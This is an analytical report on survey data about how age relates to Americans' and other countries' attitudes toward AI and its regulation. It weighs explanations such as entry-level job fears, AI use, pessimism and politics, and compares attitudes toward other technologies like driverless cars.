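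Knowledge of AI might contribute slightly to the age difference. Younger adults in the survey rated their own knowledge higher, but the pollsters also tested respondents on what AI can already do. People 55 and over made up 47% of the high scorers, and adults under 35 were overrepresented among the low scorers. High scorers were more likely to see possible human extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79%, compared with 48% of low scorers). But the age groups' scores don't differ enough for knowledge to explain more than a few percentage points of the age difference. Some of the young low scorers may also have been clicking through the survey without reading it.

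### Who should regulate?

People who want stronger rules may still doubt that the government can enforce them. In May 2026, CBS News asked adults whether government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. All figures are percentages.

| Answer | Under 30 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly will | 13 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Probably will | 26 | 25 | 24 | 32 |
| Probably will not | 38 | 45 | 52 | 52 |
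| Certainly will not | 23 | 24 | 21 | 12 |

Combining the two positive answers, 39% of under-30s and 36% of people 65 and over were positive, a 3-point gap well within the margin of error of about 8 points. But under-30s were more likely to choose either extreme. The share who were certain that policy will work was 9 points higher among them than in the oldest group, and the share who were certain that it won't was 11 points higher. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce. If 12% of the under-30s had answered at random, removing them would still leave 11% at "certainly will" and 23% at "certainly will not".

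Views on this also differ more by party than by age. In the CBS News poll, 52% of Republicans expected government policy to ensure appropriate use of AI, compared with 20% of Democrats. Confidence in politicians on AI was limited in September. Labow found that 31% of adults approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI, and that more people trusted neither party to handle it better (39%) than trusted the Democrats (23%) or the Republicans (21%).

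The age groups seem to differ over whether companies should regulate themselves. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, Balara reports, voters 65 and over preferred Congress to oversee AI, while younger voters preferred the tech industry to monitor its own products. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern six months later, with 35% of voters under 35 choosing standards set and checked by companies, compared with 15% of the oldest group. But more voters under 35 (49%) chose government standards.

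Distrust of government could help explain why young voters surveyed by the institute opposed some rules more than others. The proposals with the widest age gaps give federal officials a role, and the institute told respondents that critics feared too much government influence or control. The gap was much smaller on guardrails, which the institute described as duties for companies without saying who would enforce them. But the gap was only 13 points on government safety testing, which also gives officials a role and came with a similar warning.

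Dislike of the Trump administration is a less convincing explanation. If it were turning young voters against federal safety tests, Democrats should also have been less supportive of the bill that would require them, but 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported it.

Younger adults do not seem to prefer regulation by the states either. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in early 2026 who should take the lead, 50% of under-30s and 56% of people 65 and over chose the federal government, while 15% and 13% chose the states. About a third of each group was not sure. The differences between the age groups are all within the margin of error.

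Independent experts may be more acceptable to people who trust neither companies nor politicians. When Navigator Research asked adults to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. The safety standards that 86% supported in Quinnipiac's poll were also "independent" ones. If young people object mainly to government control, they should be more willing to accept rules of this kind, and the calculation from Quinnipiac's total suggests that most of them do accept them.

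Support for rules could also be lower among people who expect technical limits or the government to prevent superhuman AI, since they have less reason to want a law against building it. In the autumn 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette found that 28% of adults aged 18 to 54 expected it to be prevented, compared with 14% of those 55 and over. Most adults in both groups expected companies to develop superhuman AI (64% of the younger group and 70% of the older).

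## Why did young Americans turn against AI?

Most of the shift came from young adults changing their minds about AI, rather than from more skeptical teenagers turning 18. Fear about entry-level jobs best fits when attitudes shifted and which age groups shifted, though it probably explains only part of the change. Young people who use AI every day have also become less excited about it. General pessimism, politics, gender and education seem to matter less. Older people's lack of opinion widens one of Pew's age gaps but doesn't explain why young people changed their minds.

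### Most of the change happened among the same people

New adults alone can't account for the rise in concern among under-30s in Pew's surveys, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026. Five of the twelve birth years in this age group were new by 2026. If concern in the other seven had stayed at 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be concerned to bring the total to 55%. This assumes that all twelve birth years are the same size, but even if the newcomers made up 45% of the group instead of 42%, 84% of them would still have to be concerned.

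A more realistic assumption is that 61% of the newcomers were concerned, the highest share Pew has recorded in any age group. About 51% of the people who stayed in the bracket would then have been concerned by 2026, 20 points more than in 2021.

Replacement explains even less of the rise since 2024, when 39% of under-30s were concerned. Only about two of the group's twelve birth years have changed since then. Even if every newcomer had been concerned, the share concerned would have reached only 49% without a change in other members' views.

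A second series shows the same thing. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. By the same calculation, new birth years entering the group could have raised the 2024 figure to 39% at most.

So this is mainly period change, but it did not affect all ages equally. The share of all adults who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, while among under-30s it rose from 30% to 47%. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among older adults must have fallen by about 5 points. A good explanation therefore has to account for why young people turned against AI when older people on the whole did not, and why they did so mostly after 2024.

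### Exposure through use

Young people use AI the most, so they may have seen more of its faults. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so users were not more worried about every danger.

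That 26-point difference does not show that using AI makes people worry, because age would produce some of it. Young people were more likely both to use AI and to fear extinction. Suppose under-30s made up 40% of frequent users and 10% of non-users, while people 65 and over made up 10% of frequent users and 35% of non-users. Given how concerned each age group was, frequent users would be about 8 points more concerned than non-users even if using AI had no effect.

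Other traits could explain more of the gap in concern between users and non-users. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026), which analyzes Pew data from August 2024, notes that education, work, digital skills, prior optimism and perception of risk all affect whether people take up AI. Worry could also have led to use, if people who had read alarming things about AI in early 2023 tried ChatGPT to see for themselves. And many non-users may not have had an opinion about AI yet, in which case they wouldn't have been counted as concerned. YouGov found that frequent users were much less likely than Americans overall to be unsure about a pause in AI development. Nearly everyone has an opinion about nuclear weapons, which would explain why users and non-users gave the same answers about them.

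By 2026, young people who often used AI felt better about it than those who didn't. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29. These are the percentages who agreed that AI made them feel each emotion.

| Feeling | Use AI daily | Never use AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 69 | 28 |
| Excited | 44 | 4 |
| Hopeful | 38 | 2 |
| Anxious | 28 | 60 |
| Angry | 18 | 59 |

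The contrast with 2023 is partly because the surveys asked different questions, since someone can enjoy using AI and still fear that it will end humanity. The reasons for not using AI have probably changed too. A few months after ChatGPT's release, most non-users had probably not tried it yet, but a 20-year-old who never uses AI in 2026 has more likely decided against it. Anger may therefore be the reason for not using AI rather than the result.

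Changes over time suggest that greater use of AI is not the main cause, and they are better evidence than comparisons between users and non-users. Gallup found that the share of young people using AI at least weekly hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, staying at about half, while the share who were excited fell by 14 points and the share who were angry rose by 9. In Pew's data, too, chatbot use since 2024 has grown more among people aged 30 to 49 than among under-30s, but concern has risen much less in the older group.

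Exposure could still matter if it builds up over time. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for two years knows its failings better than someone who began last month, though both count as daily users. Respondents seem disappointed with the product. Among daily users, excitement fell by 18 points in a year and hope by 11. The share of all respondents who agreed that AI helps them work faster fell from 66% to 56%, and 80% thought AI tools were at least somewhat likely to make learning harder in the future.

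But daily users did not become noticeably angrier or more anxious, so the rise in anger, from 22% to 31% of the full sample, must have come mainly from everyone else. If daily users were 22% of the sample in both years and 18% of them were angry in both, then anger among the rest rose from about 23% to 35%. Regular users seem to have lost enthusiasm, but use alone can't explain why people who use AI less, or not at all, grew more hostile to it.

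### The market for entry-level jobs

Young Americans became more worried about AI's effect on work around the time they turned against it. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026, while the share who expected more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. Gallup also found that 48% of young people with jobs thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% a year earlier.

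Pew's results for the four age groups also fit. This table compares two changes between 2024 and 2026, in percentage points, using figures from McClain and Park.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs | More concerned than excited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | +8 | +4 |
| 65+ | +5 | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 | −9 |

The more a group came to expect job losses, the more its concern about AI rose. There are only four groups, and several of these changes are small enough to be chance, but if the two columns were unrelated, the groups would be in the same order in both only one time in 24. Both changes could also have another cause, such as a more negative view of AI in general that makes people more pessimistic about jobs too.

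Gallup's Zach Hrynowski suggests in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that poorer prospects for entry-level workers may be driving the anger. He notes that the oldest members of Generation Z are the angriest, which is some evidence for this because they are the ones looking for work or just starting out. They also use AI less than schoolchildren do, and people who use AI less tend to be angrier, but this can't explain much of the age difference in anger. Weekly use was 48% among Generation Z adults and 56% among schoolchildren. Even if that 8-point gap consisted entirely of adults who never use AI instead of using it daily, the 41-point difference in anger between those two groups would add only about 3 points to the adults' figure.

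Teenagers' answers are also consistent with the idea that worry about jobs turned young adults against AI. When Pew surveyed teenagers, more expected AI to be good for their own lives than bad, the opposite of the result for adults under 30. Most teenagers are still some years away from looking for full-time work.

Older workers expect job losses too. Gallup found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who thought AI would reduce jobs rose from 75% to 84% in the same year, so they were more pessimistic about jobs than the young. Yet Pew found that people aged 50 to 64 had become less concerned about AI overall. If job fears turned young people against AI, expecting losses somewhere in the economy can't be enough. People probably have to feel that the losses threaten their own plans. But young people who already have jobs are no more worried than other workers about losing them to AI, so the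 fear would have to be mostly about getting hired.

The change in expectations is also too small to explain the whole shift. Suppose people who expect job losses are 40 points more likely than others to be mainly concerned about AI, which would be a very large difference. A 12-point rise in the share expecting losses would then raise concern among under-30s by about 5 points, compared with an actual rise of 16. The explanation can account for more only if people who already expected job losses in 2024 now take them more seriously. That could well have happened, but these questions don't measure it.

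AI may not be the main cause of young people's trouble finding work. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) cites reporting that remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners may be reducing hiring of young office workers. This matters for economic policy, but it is only a weak objection to the idea that the job market turned young people against AI. Graduates who blame AI for their trouble finding jobs will resent it whether or not they are right.

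### Pessimism about everything

Young Americans may have turned against AI because they have turned against most things. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' fall 2025 Youth Poll, only 13% of 18- to 29-year-olds thought the country was headed in the right direction. *America, meet your alienated youth* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes their low confidence in government, political parties and the mainstream media, and reports that 43% were struggling financially or getting by with limited security. Axios reports that 68% of people under 35 viewed socialism positively or neutrally in a summer 2026 poll, compared with 47% for capitalism.

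People who distrust big institutions have reason to distrust AI, since a few very large companies build it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* shows that the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% between 2025 and 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Trust among all adults fell by only 4 points.

Young people were already pessimistic when they liked AI better. In the spring of 2023, 62% of under-30s told YouGov they were concerned about the human race ending, and that summer Pew found them much more likely than the oldest adults to be excited about AI. Pessimism could explain the turn against AI only if it had grown since 2024, and the evidence that it did is weak. Lichtenberg notes that the figure for financial strain was similar in Harvard's previous poll, in the spring of 2025, although concern about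 AI was rising quickly around that time. The Harvard and Axios polls also left out older people, so they don't show whether the young are gloomier than everyone else.

Young people's views of AI have not worsened in every respect. Gallup found that their anger about AI rose over a year while their anxiety stayed the same, and the share of schoolchildren who thought they would leave high school knowing how to use AI rose 12 points to 56%. If general gloom explained the turn against AI, it should have affected these answers too. Distrust of institutions may still have made young people quicker to blame AI companies once they had a specific grievance, such as trouble finding a job.

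### Politics, gender and education

Young adults differ from older ones in politics and education, but those differences change slowly. The shares of liberals, conservatives and graduates among people under 30 can't have shifted enough in two years to raise concern by 16 points. Politics and education can explain the rise only if some groups of young people changed their minds much more than others.

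There is some evidence that politics contributed. In YouGov's polls, concern about AI ending humanity has risen since 2023 among liberals but hardly at all among conservatives. Young adults are only somewhat more liberal than older ones, so this difference would probably have raised their concern by only about 3 points relative to older people's. Doubts about AI have also spread on the right. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI*, trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%.

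Women tend to be more worried about AI than men, but that alone doesn't explain why young people turned against it. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern among 1,330 American adults surveyed in May 2024 was linked with gender, trust in science, experience of using AI and support for caution over unrestricted innovation. Using British data, *Women Worry, Men Adopt* (2026) found that perceived risk was a better predictor of how often women used AI than of how often men did, in every age group. Women are about half of every age group and a slightly larger share of the oldest, so if anything, gender should make older people a little more worried. Young women may have soured on AI faster than young men, but testing that would require data over time broken down by both age and gender.

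Education seems to matter even less. In the poll Axios reported, people who had finished college long ago and people who had never gone gave similar answers. In the fall 2025 Harvard poll, college graduates were only 7 points more likely than people without a degree to expect AI to take opportunities away from them.

### Older people with no opinion

The last explanation is that including unsure respondents in the percentages widens the age gap. In the February 2026 survey by Gottfried and colleagues, people 65 and over were much more likely than younger people to be unsure how AI would affect society. Leaving out unsure respondents narrows the gap in the share expecting harm from 13 points to 8 (52% against 44%).

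This calculation assumes that unsure people would split the same way as others their age who gave an opinion, though they might not. But if unsure young people did split that way, the gap would disappear only if about 82% of unsure older people expected harm, nearly twice the share among older people who gave an opinion. Young adults are almost certainly more pessimistic, but by somewhat less than the published figures suggest.

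None of this helps explain why young people turned against AI. The question about whether people are more concerned or excited has no "not sure" option. Young people's answers to it changed, while concern among people 65 and over was the same in 2024 and 2026.

### Does age matter when other traits are held constant?

Researchers can use regression to estimate how much age matters among people who are alike in other ways. Much of this research uses data from before young Americans turned against AI, and it often reflects the older pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that younger, more educated and male respondents tend to be more positive about AI in every field. These studies are therefore better evidence on whether age itself matters than on why opinion changed.

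*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a mid-2023 survey of 1,098 American adults. It models support for slowing AI development and for banning advanced AI, each on a seven-point scale, and adds more traits in steps. The age coefficients show how many standard deviations support rises when age rises by one standard deviation.

| Held constant | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI |
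| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender, race, income, education, politics and exposure to AI | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Also trust in government, AI companies and AI | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Also perceived risk | 0.09 | 0.08 |

All the coefficients are small, and only those in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. If one standard deviation of age is about 17 years, the first model predicts that a 70-year-old will score about half a point higher than a 20-year-old on slowing AI.

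Trust explains most of the age difference in the first row. People who trusted AI and the companies building it supported restrictions less, and the drop in the coefficients implies that older people were less trusting on balance.

It may seem odd that the age difference returns when perceived risk is added. The reason is that older people saw less risk, which can be worked out from the table. When a model leaves out perceived risk, its age coefficient combines two things:

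age coefficient without risk = age coefficient with risk + (effect of perceived risk × link between age and perceived risk)

Bullock and colleagues put the effect of perceived risk at 0.49 for slowing AI and 0.59 for a ban. The link between age and perceived risk must therefore be (0.03 − 0.09) / 0.49, or −0.12, based on the figures for slowing, and (0.01 − 0.08) / 0.59, also −0.12, based on those for a ban. So among people with equal trust and similar backgrounds, older Americans thought AI somewhat less dangerous than younger ones did in 2023, which fits YouGov's finding that spring that the young were more afraid of extinction. But among people who trusted AI equally and thought it equally dangerous, older Americans wanted more restraint. The more worried age group therefore need not be the one that favors stricter rules.

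The largest study, and the most recent, finds a clearer age effect. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed, from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. Their weighted linear regression held constant gender, education, income, occupation, political ideology, knowledge of AI, perceived risk, trust in government and technology firms, and country. Compared with people aged 18 to 34, support was

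- 0.18 points higher at ages 35 to 49
- 0.45 points higher at 50 to 64
- 0.60 points higher at 65 and over.

All three differences are statistically significant. The last is about as large as the difference between people who see high and low risk in AI (0.63 points), so age still predicts answers here after the controls. But respondents came from commercial panels that filled quotas, and careless answers may account for part of the effect. If attentive people of every age averaged 5.8, and 15% of the youngest group answered at random, averaging 4, the youngest group would score about 0.27 points too low, which is less than half of the difference between the youngest and oldest groups.

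Age mattered little in two other studies. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a model of how answers and traits depend on one another. In a version with only demographic traits, 71% of people aged 14 to 29 considered European Union rules on AI appropriate, compared with 41% of all respondents. The age differences largely vanished once the model included people's optimism and concern about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found no significant link between age and support for regulation in surveys from 2022 and 2023 (a coefficient of −0.003), but Republicans were clearly less supportive. Local officials follow politics closely and may divide along party lines more than the public does.

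Statistical controls can also make an age difference look larger than it is in practice. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* found that younger patients had lower odds of being concerned about data protection after adjusting for other traits, with an odds ratio of 0.62. Without adjustment, 53.3% of patients aged 48 or younger were concerned, compared with 53.4% of older patients. The adjusted figure may be right for patients who differ only in age, but the unadjusted percentages are more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its younger patients are less worried.

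## Is the age pattern the same outside the United States?

In early 2025, older people were still clearly more concerned about AI than younger people in most other countries with data, much as they had been in the United States in 2024. There is no clear sign yet that young people elsewhere have turned against AI as young Americans have, but much of the evidence dates from before the American age gap closed. Young Europeans seem to worry more than older ones about losing work to AI, though.

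### Pew's survey of 25 countries

Pew asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June, whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally, and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in Italy and the United States.

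This table shows the percentage who were more concerned than excited in the five countries with the largest age gaps, the three with the smallest clear gaps, and the United Kingdom. The youngest and oldest brackets are wider than those in Pew's American series.

| Country | 18–34 | 35–49 | 50+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | 18 | 45 | 59 | −41 |
| Brazil | 32 | 52 | 60 | −28 |
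| Argentina | 25 | 43 | 51 | −26 |
| Italy | 34 | 41 | 58 | −24 |
| Japan | 14 | 16 | 38 | −24 |
| United Kingdom | 31 | 35 | 46 | −15 |
| Sweden | 24 | 26 | 36 | −12 |
| South Africa | 26 | 32 | 35 | −9 |
| United States | 47 | 48 | 54 | −7 |

Older people were significantly more concerned than young people in 19 of the 25 countries, including the United States. The difference was not significant in the other six (India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey).

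The typical gap abroad was close to the American gap of 2024. Comparing them requires converting the American figures to the wider brackets. People aged 30 to 34 are about 30% of adults under 35, and there are roughly as many Americans aged 50 to 64 as 65 and over. If people in their early thirties answered like everyone aged 30 to 49, the American gap would be about

- −16 points in 2024
- −7 points in 2025
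- +1 point in 2026.

The 2025 result matches the gap Pew published, so the conversion seems to work. The median gap in the 24 other countries was −15, assuming the gaps in the six countries without a significant difference were smaller than that.

Like the United States in 2026, those six countries had no clear age gap, but between 16% and 32% of their adults were mainly concerned about AI, compared with the 52% that Pew Research Center found in the United States in June 2026.

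The six countries may have had no age gap partly because AI was still unfamiliar there. They are among the seven countries where the fewest people had heard a lot about AI, from 12% in Kenya to 21% in South Korea. But the seventh is Mexico, where the age gap was −18. Awareness was only slightly higher in Brazil and Argentina, which had two of the widest gaps. Unfamiliarity also does not easily explain the result in South Korea, where 52% of people under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those 50 and over, yet the two groups were about equally concerned.

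In countries with young populations, Pew may also have interviewed too few older people to detect a moderate gap. In a sample of 1,000 with 500 people under 35 and 150 aged 50 or over, the margin of error after weighting would be about 10 points.

The age at which concern changes most also varies by country. In Japan, Australia, Canada and the Netherlands, people aged 35 to 49 were about as concerned as those under 35, and concern was 14 to 22 points higher among people 50 and over. In Greece and Brazil, the largest difference was between people under 35 and those aged 35 to 49. A single explanation may not fit both the countries where older people stand out and those where young people do.

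Internet use could explain part of the age gap in Greece. Among Greeks who were online almost constantly, 20% were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those online less often, and constant users are probably younger on average. But age may instead explain the difference between these two groups, as it may for American users and non-users of AI.

Young people abroad were often more excited about AI too. In Israel, 46% of people under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15% of those 50 and over. In the United States, no age group has been above 25% in any year since Pew began asking.

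### Jobs in Europe

The European Commission's *European Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) has a section on how consumers expect AI to affect productivity, the quality of their work and job security. According to The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026), a Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026 found that younger, lower-income and less-educated respondents were the most afraid of losing work to AI.

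These groups overlap. A 20-year-old is more likely than a 45-year-old to have a low income and still be in education, so income and schooling may account for some of the age difference. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the age groups were, or whether most people in any of them were afraid. In Cyprus, for example, the vast majority weren't worried about losing their jobs to AI, according to Politis' *AI Use Grows in Cyprus, 57% of Consumers on Board*, a report on the AI questions the Commission added to the EU's regular consumer surveys in March 2026.

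In the Netherlands, young adults were also among the most likely to think AI could do some of their work. Digital Watch's *AI sparks worry over job loss and skill decline* describes a 2025 survey by the national statistics office in which 41% of employees thought AI could perform part of their job, though only 4% feared it would replace them entirely. More-educated workers were also especially likely to think AI could do some of their work, whereas in the Commission's survey the less educated were more afraid. This is probably because the surveys asked different questions. An accountant may think AI could prepare half of her reports and still feel safe in her job, while a warehouse worker may think AI could do less of his work but still feel easier to replace.

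When asked about technology in general, young Europeans seem more hopeful than older ones. Euronews (2025) reported a survey in March 2025 in which 71% of people aged 15 to 24 had a positive view of new technologies' impact on their job, compared with 61% of those 55 and over. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, describes another survey in which Europeans were almost evenly split between positive and negative views of technological change, with young people somewhat more optimistic. About 40% of all respondents thought AI put their jobs at risk.

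### Britain

In Britain, people aged 18 to 34 were generally more optimistic than older people about AI's impact on society and on themselves in the summer of 2024. This finding comes from *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), a regular survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which covered 4,947 adults online. Overall, 43% expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 33% a negative one. Older people were still less optimistic in a regression that controlled for sex, education, social class and ability to explain AI.

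Older people were also less likely to expect AI to improve job opportunities for themselves and their families. This resembles the American pattern that year, when under-30s were less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Health care was an exception, where 56% of people over 55 expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 52% of all adults. Younger people worried more about the environment, as they do in the United States. When DSIT asked about the greatest risks of using data, 16% of people aged 18 to 34 chose environmental harm, compared with 7% of those 55 and over. That question was about data in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence about AI.

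In a much larger survey, 38% of people aged 16 to 19 were very concerned about harmful AI-generated content, compared with 57% of all adults and 52% of people 85 and over. DSIT (2026) wrote to randomly chosen addresses and collected answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026.

Including those who were "somewhat concerned" brings the totals to 77% for the youngest group, 75% for the oldest and 88% for all adults, so the youngest and oldest groups are less concerned than people in between. The two groups may have different reasons. While 84% of people aged 16 to 19 said they knew a lot or a fair amount about AI, only 9% of those 85 and over did. Some older people may not have encountered much AI-generated content, while teenagers may think they can recognize it, as many young Americans do.

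### Rules and regulators

In DSIT's address-based survey of British adults, 80% thought legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, 78% to make their development more transparent and 71% to prevent AI from replacing jobs. Most young adults must have wanted legislation on safety. If people under 35 are 30% of adults, then even if 90% of older adults wanted it, about 57% of the younger group must have wanted it too.

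Older Britons seem more reluctant to hand decisions to AI. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence*, which uses a probability panel, reports that in late 2024 nearly a third of adults preferred humans to make and explain decisions, and that this preference increased with age. The preference is a form of caution, but a person can hold it without wanting new laws.

Results on age and support for regulation differ across studies covering other countries. Older people were more supportive in Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey, while younger people were more supportive in the Bayesian network study of the European Union's AI rules. The results differ perhaps because someone who wants strict regulation might reject the EU's rules as too weak.

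Age also affects which governments people trust to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues found that younger adults were more likely than older adults to trust China in 19 countries and the United States in 10. In Nigeria, 82% of people under 35 trusted the United States, compared with 65% of those 50 and over. These answers probably reflect opinions of the countries more than opinions of AI. In Turkey, for instance, 55% of people with a favorable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those with an unfavorable view.

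### What limits comparison

Translation affects measured levels of concern more than it affects age gaps. The words for "concerned" and "excited" may be stronger in one language than another, which could make one country look more worried than its neighbor. But young and old people in the same country usually answer questions with the same wording, so the gap between them should be more reliable, unless they understand the words differently.

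The share of people who didn't answer also varies widely by country. Pew's three published answers add up to 99% in South Korea but 74% in India, so about a quarter of Indians surveyed gave none of them. Among Indians who did answer, 26% were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of the full Indian sample. In ten of the countries with a significant age gap, including Greece, Brazil and Italy, older people were less likely to answer than younger people. Excluding people who didn't answer would therefore make older people in those countries look even more concerned and widen the gap.

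Pew interviewed people by phone or face to face in nearly all the countries outside the United States, which helps it reach people who aren't online, many of whom are old or poor. Internet surveys miss them. In Britain, DSIT found that about 19% of people 65 and over don't go online. To reach such people, the 2024 tracker added a phone sample of adults who barely use digital technology. In that sample, 51% expected AI to affect them badly, compared with 29% of the online sample.

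Suppose older people who are online are no more pessimistic than the online sample as a whole, and those who are offline answer like the phone sample. The true share of people 65 and over expecting harm to themselves would be

0.81 × 29 + 0.19 × 51 = 33%

An online survey would report 29%, understating older people's pessimism by about 4 points. The error could be larger in countries where fewer people have internet access. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) addresses this problem by oversampling people with low digital skills in its November 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents.

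Countries also differ in how much people use AI. Eurofound's *Who uses generative AI* puts use in 2025 at 17.8% in Romania and 48.4% in Denmark. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* reports that 26% of weekly users see AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of people who don't use it. If users and non-users in Romania and Denmark had the same views as those British groups, the difference in use alone would lead 51% of Romanians and 41% of Danes to see AI as a risk.

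Adjusting for use could be misleading, however, because more use doesn't always bring more favorable views, as the change among young Americans shows.

### Has the American reversal happened anywhere else?

Pew surveyed other countries too early to show whether their age pattern now matches that of the United States. The survey ended in those countries in April 2025, and Americans under 30 did not become about as concerned as the oldest group until 2026. Young people in Greece or Japan could also have changed their minds after the survey.

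British university students were more positive about AI than the general public in April 2026. For King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), Opinium surveyed 1,000 students that month, along with separate samples of the general public, young people and employers. Euronews (2026) reports that almost half of the students thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the public. Female students were less positive than male students (38% against 52%), but still more positive than the public. Young Americans, by contrast, had been no more positive than older Americans two months earlier.

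Students are not typical of young adults, and young adults who don't go to university may be more worried about AI. But they would have to be much more negative than students to reverse the British pattern. If students are a third of young adults and 45% of them are positive, fewer than 20% of other young adults would have to be positive for the overall share among young adults to fall below the public's 28%.

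The Commission found that young Europeans were among the most afraid of losing work to AI. This is the closest parallel to the American change, in which fear about entry-level jobs probably played a part. But a single survey can't show whether fear among young Europeans is growing, and the more positive 2025 survey asked about new technologies in general. Young Europeans may have the same worry about work without having turned against AI as a whole.

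## Are younger people less cautious about other new technologies?

Younger people are less cautious about some new technologies. Young Americans are far more enthusiastic than older ones about driverless cars and far less likely to want more regulation of them. They are also less willing to restrict minors' use of social media. But older people have a better opinion of computers and smartphones, and young Republicans are warier of nuclear power than older Republicans. Younger people therefore don't seem to like technology more in general.

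### Technology in general

YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) provides the broadest comparison. It surveyed 2,177 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel in February and March. These are the percentages of respondents who thought each technology had affected society positively.

| Technology | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smartphones | 58 | 55 | 61 | 71 | −13 |
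| Computers | 74 | 69 | 78 | 86 | −12 |
| The internet | 68 | 60 | 64 | 71 | −3 |
| Television | 62 | 48 | 54 | 64 | −2 |
| AI | 31 | 30 | 27 | 29 | +2 |
| Social media | 35 | 23 | 22 | 26 | +9 |
| Technology overall | 49 | 42 | 48 | 55 | −6 |

The margin of error for comparing the youngest and oldest groups is about 7 to 9 points, so only the gaps for smartphones, computers and social media are clear. Careless answers could account for about half of the gap on computers. If 12% of under-30s had picked answers at random, removing them would raise the group's figure from 74% to about 80%. The same correction would still leave a 10-point gap on smartphones.

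Younger adults also report more harm from technology in their own lives. YouGov found that 52% of under-30s thought it had a negative effect on their sleep, compared with 38% of older adults. The figures were 49% and 35% for attention span, and 30% and 16% for self-esteem. Even so, about two-thirds of both the youngest and the oldest group thought technology had been good for their lives overall.

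The age groups worry about different things. Under-30s were more likely than people 65 and over to be concerned about technology's effects on creativity and the arts (64% versus 50%), the environment (71% versus 58%) and physical health (64% versus 51%). Older people were more likely to be concerned about public safety (73% versus 62%).

YouGov also asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. This concerned 45% of under-30s and 34% of people 65 and over, a gap slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Respondents could have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses instead of AI, so the result can't be compared directly with the 30-point gap on AI in 2023. But it suggests that in early 2026 younger people were still somewhat more worried about a technological catastrophe.

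Among under-30s, 69% wanted more regulation of technology companies, compared with 75% of people 65 and over. That 6-point difference is within the margin of error.

### Driverless cars

The age gaps on driverless cars are much wider. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports a May survey of 1,112 adult citizens. All figures are percentages.

| View | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ | Age gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
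| Enthusiastic about their development | 47 | 38 | 28 | 16 | +31 |
| Worried about their use | 60 | 58 | 74 | 81 | −21 |
| Would feel unsafe as a passenger | 43 | 49 | 66 | 79 | −36 |
| Oppose driverless taxis in their own town | 38 | 43 | 56 | 65 | −27 |
| Want more regulation | 53 | 60 | 79 | 87 | −34 |

Every gap is well above the margin of error of about 12 points. Careless answers can't explain the gap on regulation either. Even if a quarter of under-30s had answered at random, removing them would raise the age group's support for more regulation only to about 60%.

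Surveys with random samples also show higher approval among younger people. In 2021, Pew Research Center found that 53% of people 50 and over thought widespread use of driverless cars would be bad for society, compared with 37% of younger adults. In the same survey, 25% of the older group said they would ride in one, compared with 47% of the younger group. These figures measure approval, so the evidence for the very wide gap on regulation still comes only from YouGov's volunteers.

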